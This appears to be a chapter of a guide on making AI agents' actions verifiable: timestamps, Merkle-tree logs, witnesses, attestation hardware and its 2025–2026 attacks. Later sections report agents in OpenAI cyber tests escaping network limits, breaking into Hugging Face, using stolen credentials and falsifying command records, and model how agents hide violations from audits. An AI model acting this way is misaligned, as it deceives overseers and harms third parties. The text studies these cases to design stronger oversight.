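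Suppose the shop holds certificate 5,001 and a supplier doubts its date. The supplier can ask the holder of certificate 5,002 for a copy, check that it contains the shop's hash, and then do the same with 5,003 and later certificates. The service can't date a document too late, because the certificate would have to include hashes from requests that nobody has sent yet. It can't date one too early either, because other customers already hold the certificates issued just after the false date, and those don't contain the document's hash.

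The service could still cheat in one way, by inventing so many consecutive certificates for imaginary customers that the supplier gives up.

Haber and Stornetta's second solution needs no central service. The document's hash selects k people from a public directory, as if at random, and each of them signs the hash and the time. If a fraction ε of the people in the directory would help a forger, the forger has to try about ε^−k different hashes to find one that selects only helpers. With half the directory corrupt and 40 signers, that is 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion attempts. In practice, the scheme is hard to run because 40 strangers have to respond promptly to every timestamp request.

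Publishing the hash turned out to be an easier defence against an invented chain. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has used the linking method since 1995, and its current hash appears in the *New York Times*. To add a document to a past week, a forger would have to produce a chain that ends in the printed hash or replace the copies of the newspaper in libraries.

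### What a date proves

A timestamp shows that a document existed by a certain time. The document may be much older, so Haber and Stornetta advise treating a timestamp only as evidence against backdating.

According to Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), a document must mention an event that nobody could have predicted to show that it was created after a certain time. To show that it existed before a certain time, somebody must use it to cause an event that others can observe, such as a hash appearing in a newspaper. The shop's nonce shows that a refund receipt was created after the shop picked the number, because the provider couldn't have known it earlier, and a timestamp shows that the receipt existed by a certain time.

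A single mechanism can also provide both if the linking is part of the action. Haber and Stornetta give the example of a telephone switch that needs linking data from the last call before it can handle the next one, and they suggest the same for financial transactions. If a payment provider worked this way, each refund would have a fixed place between two others.

Linking also helps if somebody breaks the signature scheme later. Haber and Stornetta point out that the limits it sets on a receipt's date don't depend on digital signatures. If anyone could forge Ed25519 signatures by 2030, a receipt that entered a published chain in 2024 would still be good evidence, provided nobody could forge such signatures in 2024. A forger could produce a receipt dated 2024 with a signature that passes verification, but the receipt would not appear in the 2024 part of the chain.

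### Eight receipts in a Merkle tree

Checking a receipt against a chain can mean working through every later entry up to the hash in the newspaper. Bayer and colleagues shortened this by arranging the hashes in a tree, a structure named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Here is one for eight receipts:

```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
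        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The bottom row holds the hash of each receipt. Each higher hash comes from joining the two hashes below it and hashing the result, so h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2). The root therefore depends on all eight receipts.

Suppose receipt 3 is the €120 refund and the bookkeeper already has the correct root. To prove that the receipt is in the tree, the log supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The bookkeeper then calculates:

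1. h3 from the receipt itself
2. h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
3. h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)
4. root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the last result matches the root, the receipt is in the tree. Changing the amount to €1,200 would change h3 and every hash above it. To make the altered receipt match the same root, a forger would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256.

The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, so it needs about log₂ n hashes for n receipts, or 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, a proof from a tree of a billion receipts is 960 bytes. The bookkeeper can check it without seeing anybody else's receipts.

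### Proving that the log only grew

The root changes whenever the log gains an entry. A bookkeeper who saved last week's root needs to know that the new tree still contains everything in the old one, in the same order.

Suppose the log had six receipts last week and has eight now. The old root was H(h1234 ‖ h56). The log supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The bookkeeper recalculates the old root from the first two, then calculates h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78) and the new root, H(h1234 ‖ h5678). If the results match the log's old and new roots, the first six receipts are unchanged, because the same h1234 and h56 appear in both trees. If somebody had removed receipt 3, no set of hashes would produce both roots. This consistency proof also grows with log₂ n, so it stays short for very large logs.

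### Different histories for different people

Both proofs start from a root, and the bookkeeper usually gets the root from the company that runs the log. That company could keep two trees, showing the shop one that contains the €120 receipt and the shop's auditor one that doesn't. Each tree would grow properly, and the shop and the auditor would both keep receiving valid proofs.

The bookkeeper and the auditor can discover this just by comparing roots. If the company signed two different roots for a log of the same size, the two signatures together prove that it cheated. But they may never think to compare, and other readers of the log don't know each other.

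Independent organisations called witnesses compare a log's roots for its users. Each witness remembers the last root it saw from the log. When the log has a new root, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs the root only if the new tree extends the old one. The witness doesn't read the receipts, so this takes little computation. The bookkeeper accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

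The number of signatures needed depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are n witnesses and the bookkeeper requires k signatures. Two conflicting roots need 2k signatures between them, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. If the bookkeeper requires three of five, one dishonest witness can be enough. Two honest witnesses see and sign one history, the other two see and sign the other, and the dishonest one signs both. If the bookkeeper requires four of five, at least three witnesses must be dishonest, but the log halts when two are offline.

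Printing a hash in a newspaper serves some of the same purpose as using a witness, because every reader of an edition sees the same hash. But it is slower and doesn't include a consistency check.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, which covers website certificates. A certificate authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a certificate in the payment provider's name to somebody else. Before Certificate Transparency, the provider had no good way to find out.

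Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs built on Merkle trees. A log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, usually within 24 hours. The main browsers reject certificates without promises from at least two logs. The payment provider can search the logs for certificates in its name and object to any it didn't request. In 2015, Google learned from the logs that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission.

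A log helps only if somebody reads it. From February 2024, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from the network company Cloudflare, which uses that internet address for its public directory service. The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025. Cloudflare admitted that its monitoring should have caught them.

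Engineers proposed that browsers and websites exchange roots to detect logs that show different histories to different users, but this was never widely used. Certificate Transparency instead depends on requiring more than one log and on a small number of organisations that watch the logs closely.

### Sigstore

Sigstore is a free service for signing open-source software, and it uses timestamps to avoid long-lived keys. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as email, and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The developer's software signs the new release, records the signature in a public log and throws the private key away.

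Anyone who downloads the release a year later will find that the certificate has expired. Their software can accept the signature only if the log or a separate timestamping service shows that the signature was made within those ten minutes. A thief who breaks into the developer's computer the next day cannot steal the signing key, because it is no longer there.

Payment providers could sign receipts this way. Doing so would narrow the gap in Sello, where someone who steals a service's key can keep making acceptable receipts until the service withdraws it. But someone who takes over the signer's account can still get a fresh certificate and sign a false receipt. The log will record that signature, and the real account holder can find it by searching the log.

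### The state of the SCITT standards

SCITT, the IETF group whose work Toraman adapted for agent receipts, is writing general standards for such logs. Its architecture document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, became a standard in June 2026. It describes how an issuer signs a statement about a product and registers it with a log, which it calls a transparency service. The log returns a receipt, which here means proof that the statement is in the log.

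*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, a companion standard by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines a compact format for that receipt, covering both inclusion and consistency proofs. An earlier version, the IETF's *COSE Receipts* (2024), already listed the tree that Certificate Transparency uses as a supported structure, so the new logs can use a design that has been in use for years. This standard and the one it accompanies are both Proposed Standards, the first level on the IETF's standards track.

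Two more documents were close to completion in late November, according to the group's page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) specifies the messages that software exchanges with a log. It has been with the IETF's editors since the steering group finished with it. The other document specifies a receipt format for one kind of log, and the steering group planned to discuss it on 17 December.

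None of these four documents is about AI agents. The group's page lists 39 related documents, mostly drafts by individuals, and more than a dozen of them deal with agents' actions, sessions or software. One author has withdrawn a proposal for agent payments. A shop can therefore ask a supplier for a standard log and a standard proof of inclusion, but not yet for a standard refund receipt.

### Genuine records and complete records

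The methods described so far protect only records that exist. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, and a consistency proof shows that it stayed there, but neither shows that the log has a receipt for everything the agent did.

As with the confirmations in the agent's mailbox, this does little harm when the bookkeeper expects a receipt, because a missing one counts against the agent. It matters when the shop wants proof that the agent refunded nobody else. An honest agent has no receipt to show for a refund it didn't make, and a folder of genuine, signed and logged receipts looks the same whether or not there was a second refund.

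*Auditable Agents* (2026) lists the two properties separately, as evidence integrity and lifecycle coverage, among five conditions that a sound audit must meet. When required evidence is missing, the paper concludes that the question can't be decided. That is also the right answer for the second refund, unless the shop has reason to think a receipt would exist.

The pages of the laboratory notebooks that Haber and Stornetta describe are numbered and sewn in, and scientists leave none blank, so a torn-out page is obvious. A payment provider could number a shop's refunds in the same way. If the shop's bookkeeper has receipts 41, 42 and 44, he can tell that 43 is missing. He can't tell whether there was a 45, so the provider would also have to state the last number it used each day.

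### Three ways to find what a log holds back

Suppose the payment provider logged a receipt for the second refund, but the log company omits it when the shop asks for its entries. Published designs offer three remedies.

In the first, the log company signs its whole answer: "These three entries are all the entries for this token among the first two million." If a fourth turns up with a valid inclusion proof, the signed answer is evidence that the company answered falsely. This deters false answers only if somebody might find the fourth entry. The payment provider is the best candidate, since it received proof of inclusion when it submitted the receipt.

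In a full audit, an auditor downloads every entry, rebuilds the tree and compares its root with the one the witnesses signed. If the log company left out a single entry, the roots won't match. The auditor then searches the entries for the shop's token, so finding it doesn't depend on chance. At Sello's 467 bytes per receipt, a log of 100 million receipts takes up about 47 GB, which a 100 Mbps office connection can download in about an hour. One auditor could do this for many shops, as organisations that watch certificate logs already do for websites.

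The third remedy is to use several logs run by unrelated companies. The payment provider sends each receipt to all of them, and the shop combines their answers. The second refund would stay hidden only if every company left it out. This takes more storage and more work from the payment provider.

None of the three can detect a receipt that nobody submitted. Certificate Transparency avoids this problem because browsers reject unlogged certificates, so an attacker gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs. The hook in K-Veritas applies the same principle by recording a tool call before it runs. For this to work with refunds, the customer's bank would have to reject any payment without a logged receipt, which banks don't do. The shop is better off comparing the log with the provider's own list of refunds.

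### Checking a sample

Finding missing receipts through a full audit of the log takes little work because a program only has to match hashes, but deciding whether the agent should have done what the receipts describe takes much more. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an extreme case from the summer of 2026, when the evaluation group METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read them.

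Most owners will check a random sample instead. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, use economic theory to work out when this is enough to keep an agent honest. In their model, the agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one that may bring it a higher reward. If it takes the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to spend hiding it, for example by rewriting its command history or moving a step to a part of the system with weaker logging. The developer commits beforehand to a random choice of audits and sets the penalty through the agent's training objective.

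A simplified version shows the main result. The agent's payoff from breaking the rules is

g − k − q × s × S

where g is what it gains, k is the cost of hiding, q is the chance of an audit, s is the chance that the evidence survives to be found, and S is the penalty. Following the rules pays 0. Let the penalty be 10. An agent that hides nothing pays no cost and an audit always catches it, while hiding costs 3 and cuts the chance of detection in an audit to 20%. Two agents face these terms (the figures are invented):

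| | Audits on 20% of actions | Audits on 50% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would gain 3 | Breaks the rules openly | Follows the rules |
| Agent that would gain 9 | Breaks the rules openly | Breaks the rules and hides it |
| Chance of catching an agent that breaks the rules | 20% | 10% |

More frequent audits deter the first agent, which no longer gains from cheating. The second agent still gains from cheating, but audits are now likely enough to make hiding it worthwhile. Violations fall by half, while the number auditors can expect to catch falls by three quarters, from 0.4 to 0.1, so anyone who judged the programme by the number caught would overestimate its success. Gans and Holden prove that more auditing never reduces hiding among agents that continue to cheat, and they give the condition under which the catch rate falls.

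Rearranging the formula gives the audit rate that deters an agent:

q ≥ (g − k) ÷ (s × S)

With hiding, the required audit rate for the second agent is (9 − 3) ÷ (0.2 × 10) = 3, or 300% of actions, which is impossible. If the developer raises the penalty to 300, auditing 10% of actions is enough. If hiding destroys the evidence completely, s is 0 and no penalty or audit rate is enough. The developer then has to make cheating less rewarding or hiding harder.

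Gans and Holden give three conditions for rare audits to deter every kind of agent. Evidence must survive attempts to hide it, the developer must be able to raise the penalty beyond the loss of the reward for the task, and the agent must be unable to find out in advance which actions will be audited. If audits cover one action in a thousand and the agent can look up the schedule, it will nearly always learn that its action won't be audited, and a harsher penalty won't deter it. A bookkeeper can meet the last condition by drawing the audit sample after the agent has finished.

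### The agents that expected an audit

Gans and Holden apply the model to the break-in that METR investigated. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit an answer string as proof. Many already had the string by unauthorised means, but they expected a check on how they had obtained it and kept attacking other systems to find a way around it. OpenAI's grader didn't perform this check. Some agents developed ways to falsify a record of their commands.

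The evidence of the main violation survived the known attempts to alter it, but Gans and Holden conclude that the other two conditions failed. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which would take away at most the credit for the task, and the grader was fixed in advance, so studying it was worthwhile. Most of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents would earn nothing by stopping, so an unauthorised attempt could not leave them worse off.

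Giving the agent credit for stopping would change that calculation. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a separate model based on evolutionary selection. In that model, a penalty for detected cheating can lead an agent that doubts it can solve a task to cheat in secret. If the task is impossible, and cheating and hiding it take little effort, only near-certain detection prevents this. Rewarding an honest report that the task can't be done avoids the problem in some cases, which is a reason for the shop to give the agent an accepted way to report that a refund failed.

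### How far the model applies

Gans and Holden's results come from a model. They did not test their controls in a working company network, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. The Hugging Face case fits the model well, but they chose it after they knew the outcome.

Two of the model's assumptions are especially doubtful. Gans and Holden assume that the agent knows the true odds of an audit, whereas the agents in July expected a check that didn't exist. They also assume that a penalty in the training objective changes what the agent prefers to do, though they accept that it may not. They add that hiding may cost an agent nothing if it uses the developer's computers. In the example above, k would then be 0, and hiding would be worthwhile at any audit rate.

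The shop is in a weaker position than the developer because it doesn't train the agent. It can refuse to pay the operator for a false refund, which is the capped penalty that failed in July, or write a larger penalty into the contract. The operator can't lose more than it is able to pay, and the contract affects the model only if the operator changes how the agent works.

The shop has more influence over whether evidence survives. A receipt that the payment provider signs and places in a witnessed log stays there whatever the agent does to its own files. The agent could still make a refund through a service that issues no receipts. Gans and Holden describe moving a step to a less closely logged part of the system as one way of hiding it.

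## Hardware that guards keys and vouches for software

A witnessed log keeps a receipt from disappearing, but it can't stop someone who has copied the signing key from adding false receipts. If the key is in an ordinary file, any program that can read the file can copy the key. Someone who steals the key this way can then sign receipts on another computer until verifiers stop accepting it. In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read the email of US government officials.

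Agents can now carry out this kind of theft. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face's systems in July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the cyber safeguards of two later OpenAI models, which then compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A shop should therefore assume that a capable agent could read any key stored in a file on the shop's network.

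### Keys that software cannot copy

Some hardware generates a key pair internally and never releases the private key. Software sends the device the hash of a receipt and gets a signature back. In the toy RSA scheme, the software would send 5 and receive 14, while the private number 7 stayed inside the device.

| Device | Where it is | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | A box or card in a data centre | Authorising bank payments, signing website certificates |
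| Security chip, such as a trusted platform module (TPM) | On a computer's circuit board or inside its processor | Unlocking the disk, identifying the computer |
| Phone enclave | A separate processor in a phone | Payments and logins, often after the user unlocks the key |

A payment provider that signed refund receipts would probably keep its signing key in a security module. Many of these modules erase their keys if somebody opens the case. An operator could keep its runtime's key in its server's security chip. Some cameras also contain a signing key.

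The shop can't tell from a signature whether the signing key is in hardware. An operator could generate the key in a file, keep a copy and claim that a chip holds it. Many devices can therefore issue a signed statement that a particular key was generated inside them and cannot leave. The device's maker certifies the key that signs this statement, so the shop relies on the maker rather than the operator.

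Some chips can compute only the signatures they were built for, which is a drawback if somebody breaks the signature scheme. For years, apps could create only P-256 keys in the iPhone's enclave, for example. P-256 is one of the curves that the recent cryptographic findings most likely affect, and anyone who can work out a private key from the public one can forge signatures without opening the chip.

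### Using a key without copying it

In 2011, an intruder issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates from the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. One was for google.com, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in security modules, but it had left the modules ready to sign, so the intruder could sign certificates without copying the keys.

A security module signs what an authorised program sends it. If an agent takes over the program that writes refund receipts, the module can't detect that the requests are now false, so it signs them. The hardware still limits the damage, because the agent can't obtain more signatures once the shop cuts off its access to the module. Signatures it has already obtained remain valid until somebody identifies them.

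Usage rules limit what an intruder can get signed. A module that receives only hashes can't apply a rule about amounts, because a hash doesn't reveal the amount on the receipt. To apply such a rule, the module has to receive the whole receipt and run a small program that reads it. It could then refuse to sign a receipt for more than €200, or a second receipt for the same order. It would still sign a false receipt for €120 if that receipt were the first for its order.

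A rate limit reduces the number of false receipts an intruder can add. Suppose a provider normally signs 30 refund receipts a day for the shop and the module stops at 40. An intruder could then add about ten false receipts a day rather than thousands. The module can also number its signatures. If its counter has reached 412 and the bookkeeper can find only 409 receipts, somebody has used the key three times without leaving a receipt on file.

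For larger refunds, the shop can require a second signature from a separate device, such as a manager's phone. The intruder would then have to control both devices or get the manager to approve the refund. Security modules can protect their own settings in a similar way, for example by requiring two of three administrators to present a card. Otherwise, an intruder with a single administrator's password could raise the limit before using the key.

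A module can also restrict a key to approved software, so that an altered receipt program can't use it. The hardware has to identify the running software to enforce this rule.

### Measuring software as it starts

When a computer starts, a small program loads a larger one, which loads the operating system, which loads everything else. Each component can hash the next one before running it and send the hash to the security chip. The chip holds a single value, which it updates each time:

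new value = H(old value ‖ component)

The chip only lets software add to the value, which returns to zero only when the machine restarts. A doctored component therefore can't erase the record of itself, because an earlier component measured it before it ran.

In this example, a short number stands for each component. The toy hash multiplies the old value by 10, adds the component's number and takes the remainder after dividing by 97.

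| Component | Number | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 12 | 0 × 10 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Operating system | 45 | 12 × 10 + 45 = 165 | 68 |
| Receipt software | 33 | 68 × 10 + 33 = 713 | 34 |

The shop expects the last value to be 34. If the operator alters the operating system so that its number becomes 46, the second value is 69 and the last is 44. Order also matters, because loading the receipt software before the operating system gives a last value of 23.

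The toy hash is too weak for real use. After the doctored operating system brings the value to 69, a third component with the number 23 would bring it back to 34. Nobody knows how to find such a component for SHA-256.

### From the measurement to a signed report

The shop's software can't read the chip in the operator's server directly, so it asks for a signed report:

1. The shop picks a nonce, for example 60317729, and sends it to the server.
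2. The security hardware puts the nonce, the measurement and the version of its own firmware into a report.
3. It signs the report with a private key that the rest of the machine can't read.
4. The shop checks the signature with the hardware's public key, then checks the certificates that link this key to the maker's root key.
5. The shop compares the nonce with the one it sent, the measurement with the value it expects, and the firmware version with the oldest one it accepts.

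Without the nonce, the operator could collect a report while the right software was running, then replace the software and present the old report.

The report also has room for data from the software, which lets the shop link the report to later receipts. When the receipt software starts, it generates a new signing key in protected memory and includes the hash of the public key in the report. The shop then knows that this key belongs to the software it has just checked, and only needs to verify an ordinary signature on each later receipt.

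The comparison is worthless if the operator supplies the expected measurement. If the receipt software is open source, outsiders can build it themselves and calculate the measurement. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the protection in AMD's server processors, lists a tool for this. The measurement changes with every update, so the shop needs a current list. Apple publishes the measurements for its Private Cloud Compute servers in a transparency log, and iPhones won't send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. This makes it hard for Apple to secretly run a special version for one customer.

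### Protected areas inside the processor

Measuring a whole computer is unwieldy because a server runs a lot of software that has nothing to do with receipts. Even if the machine starts in good order, the administrator still controls it afterward. Processor makers therefore offer trusted execution environments, which are areas of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the administrator and the rest of the machine.

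Intel's older SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software like those that cloud companies rent out. People call this confidential computing. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), it promises cloud customers that the provider can't see the computation and that a signed report confirms which code ran.

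On AMD servers, a separate security processor measures the virtual machine's starting memory and signs a report of the measurement. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the signing key as unique to the chip and its firmware version. AMD issues a certificate for each key through an online service.

Graphics chips, which run most AI models, now have a similar feature. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a procedure for Nvidia's Hopper chips in which the verifier sends a nonce and the chip returns a signed report with certificates that trace back to Nvidia. The verifier reads the chip's driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads the expected measurements for those versions from Nvidia, and compares them one by one with the measurements in the report. The verifier therefore relies on Nvidia both to certify the chip and to supply the expected measurements.

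A shop that receives separate reports from a processor and a graphics chip can't be sure that the two chips are in the same server. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) solves this by placing the graphics chip's report inside the processor's report, in the space for data from the software, so that the processor signs both. If any check fails, the network takes the machine offline.

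### What a valid report shows

If the operator runs its receipt software in a protected virtual machine, the operator can no longer read the signing key or change the program without changing the measurement. The program can connect to the payment provider from inside the protected area and check the provider's certificate itself, so the operator can't substitute a fake reply. This makes its receipts much better evidence than those from an ordinary runtime, where the operator controls everything.

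Such hardware can also help show whether the record of refunds is complete. Shen and Qin note that customers check a virtual machine's report before they give it secret keys. The shop could likewise withhold its password for the payment provider until the receipt software passes this check. If the software never reveals the password and records every refund before sending it, each refund made with that password has an entry. The operator could still delete entries, but the bookkeeper can look for gaps in their numbering.

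The attestation report covers only the code that started, not what happened in the world. If the customer's bank later rejects a refund that the provider accepted, the report is still valid. The check also doesn't detect mistakes in the code, because faulty code has a stable measurement too. If the developer's program writes "refunded" whenever the provider replies "accepted", every copy will pass the check and make the same error.

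Software can also change its behaviour after it has started. A flaw in the receipt program might let a malicious message take control of it without changing the measurement. The measurement may also leave out some of what the computer loads. Shen and Qin cite work by Takekoshi and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that a malicious host could run its own code inside a protected virtual machine through configuration tables that were not measured.

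Attestation can identify the AI model as well as the software around it, if the software checks a hash of the model's weights when it loads them. This shows whether the operator has swapped in a cheaper model and, unlike zero-knowledge proofs, lets the model run at close to normal speed. However, it requires trusting the hardware and its maker.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on this hardware. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

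| Attack | Equipment cost | What it affects | Consequence for attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | The server passes its start-up checks, and the attacker can alter protected memory afterwards |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | The attacker can sign any SGX report |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | The attacker can sign any SGX or TDX report |

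Intel and AMD had fixed BadRAM, an earlier attack by the team behind Battering RAM, with software updates, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers led the Battering RAM work. The Battering RAM device gets past those fixes because it behaves normally while the server starts. It can redirect protected memory addresses later, once a switch is flipped (The Hacker News, 2025).

According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, researchers used WireTap, an attack that only observes, to extract a server's attestation key within 45 minutes. With that key, they could have produced a valid report for software that was never running in an enclave.

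*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to current servers. The researchers built their equipment with tweezers, soldering irons and second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000. They extracted an Intel attestation key from a server with the status "UpToDate", which Intel gives to machines with no patches outstanding. One of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed with that status, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

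As a result, Nvidia's protection failed, although nobody attacked an Nvidia chip. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine report from another computer's graphics chip as their own, while running the work with no protection. Placing one report inside the other doesn't prevent this if an attacker can forge the outer one.

On AMD hardware, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, not the key that signs AMD's reports. That distinction would help a shop little if the program were its receipt software, because a forger would need only the program's signing key.

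### Why the makers do not plan a fix

All of these attacks exploit how the processor encrypts memory. On the affected servers, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone watching the traffic can't read it directly but can recognise repeats, which the researchers used to recover keys.

Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers didn't have this weakness, because they varied the encryption every time they wrote to memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The encryption is built into the chip's circuits, and Intel has indicated that no update can change it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concluded that waiting for better hardware was not realistic.

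Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and announces no fixes. AMD did release updates against another physical attack, covered in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it classed that attack as out of scope too.

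The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, trusts that company's physical security, and wants protection from hackers and from other customers on the same machine. Chuang and colleagues object that many projects use the hardware to avoid having to trust the server's owner. Some cryptocurrency networks accept any machine that presents a valid report, wherever it is. The person most likely to cheat on those networks is the owner, who has the server at home.

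Chuang and colleagues showed how a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, could steal its secrets and profit from them. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy and that its production system uses a different security model. The reply is fair, but it means that BuilderNet's security depends partly on who is allowed to handle the servers, which an attestation report cannot show.

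### Attacks that need only software

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged AMD's attestation reports without physical access to the server. They showed that someone who controls the host, meaning the software beneath the virtual machines, could mislead the security processor while it was setting up its protections. The processor then reported no problems. Tom's Hardware reports a 100% success rate in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

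AMD treated this flaw as its own responsibility. It released updates for its main server processors in November and December 2025, and published *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) in April. The document lists the lowest firmware version that a verifier should accept for each processor. A shop that checks only the signature and the measurement isn't protected by the updates, because the operator could leave the old firmware in place.

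Checking the version is useful only if old firmware can't pose as new. AMD prevents this by giving each version its own signing key. The chip has a root secret from the factory and hashes it repeatedly. With four versions, the keys would be:

- K4 = H(root secret)
- K3 = H(K4)
- K2 = H(K3)
- K1 = H(K2)

Firmware of version 2 receives K2. If somebody breaks into that firmware and steals K2, they can calculate K1, but they would have to reverse the hash to get K3. A verifier that insists on version 3 is therefore safe from the thief. (AMD's real design has up to 256 versions for each layer of firmware.)

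In May 2026, Shen and Qin published a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. It begins with a flaw in how the chip loads its firmware, which AMD had acknowledged in 2021. They then found that AMD had protected the root secret against reading but not properly against writing, which was enough to recover it. Anyone with the root secret can calculate the key for every firmware version, so a forged report can claim the newest one.

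The version keys exist to stop a weakness in old firmware from affecting newer versions, and on Milan they fail to do so. AMD nevertheless told Shen and Qin that it saw no need for action, since the attack depends on a weakness that was already public. AMD can't remove the original flaw with an update, because the first code the chip runs is fixed at manufacture. A cautious verifier can refuse reports from Milan processors, which it can recognise by their certificates.

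The signatures on the reports may also be a weak point. Intel signs SGX and TDX reports with P-256, while AMD and Nvidia use P-384, a larger curve that the NSA still accepts. If P-256 is as weak as Valsorda and others suspect, someone might eventually forge Intel's reports from the public keys alone, without an interposer or access to the server.

### Who has access to the server

An agent would need a person to fit a circuit board into a server, so the three attacks of 2025 are mainly a concern about people. The attacks of 2026 need control of the host, which an agent working inside a rented virtual machine doesn't have. It would first have to break out of the virtual machine or steal an administrator's login. AISI's simulated network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so the strongest models might manage something like this even on a well-run network. The shop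 therefore shouldn't treat an agent's inability to touch the hardware as a guarantee. It would still be easier for an agent to take over a program that is allowed to sign, and usage limits and separate approval protect against that.

How easily the operator can forge a report depends on where the server is. If it rents a protected virtual machine from a large cloud company, it controls neither the host nor the building, so it would need help from inside the cloud company to use any of these methods. If it owns the server, it can change the host's software, open the case and take as long as it likes. It can also afford the equipment, which costs less than €1,000, because it earns a fee on every completed refund.

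An ordinary attestation report doesn't show which of these is the case. Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that several projects are implementing. One is to verify that a machine is in a secure data centre, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to do. The other is to accept only listed processors known to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation holding a machine should endorse it. The shop would then check two signatures, one from the chip's maker and one from the company that guards the building.

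The second signature is a company's promise about physical security and staff, so it is only as trustworthy as that company. A large cloud provider has a reputation to lose and little stake in one shop's refunds. If an operator endorses its own server, the shop still has only the operator's word. The shop should ask such an operator for receipts signed by the payment provider, because the operator can't enter the building where the provider keeps its signing key.

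## Cameras, location signals and seals

A payment provider can confirm a refund because the refund is an entry in its own ledger. But a ledger can't confirm that the replacement coffee machine reached a doorstep. Software can only get evidence of that from a camera, a location receiver, some other sensor or a person. The same is true when a technician repairs a machine or a warehouse reports 500 boxes in stock. A photograph used to be fair evidence in such cases because faking one took skill or a trip to the place, but image generators have removed most of that effort.

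### Fake receipts and a fake delivery

AI-made receipts spread quickly in expense fraud. AppZen sells software that detects fake receipts, which it promotes in *AI-generated fake receipts*. In March 2025, none of the fakes it flagged were AI-made. By mid-May 2026, 70.8% were, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). The figure is based on 1,471 AI-made receipts, which 745 employees at 174 companies used to claim $148,143. *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls* (Corbeels, 2026) adds that AI fakes overtook those made from online templates only in April 2026.

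The 70.8% is a share of the fakes that AppZen caught, not of all receipts. AppZen's technology chief says in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that all fakes together are still an extremely small percentage of the receipts employees submit.

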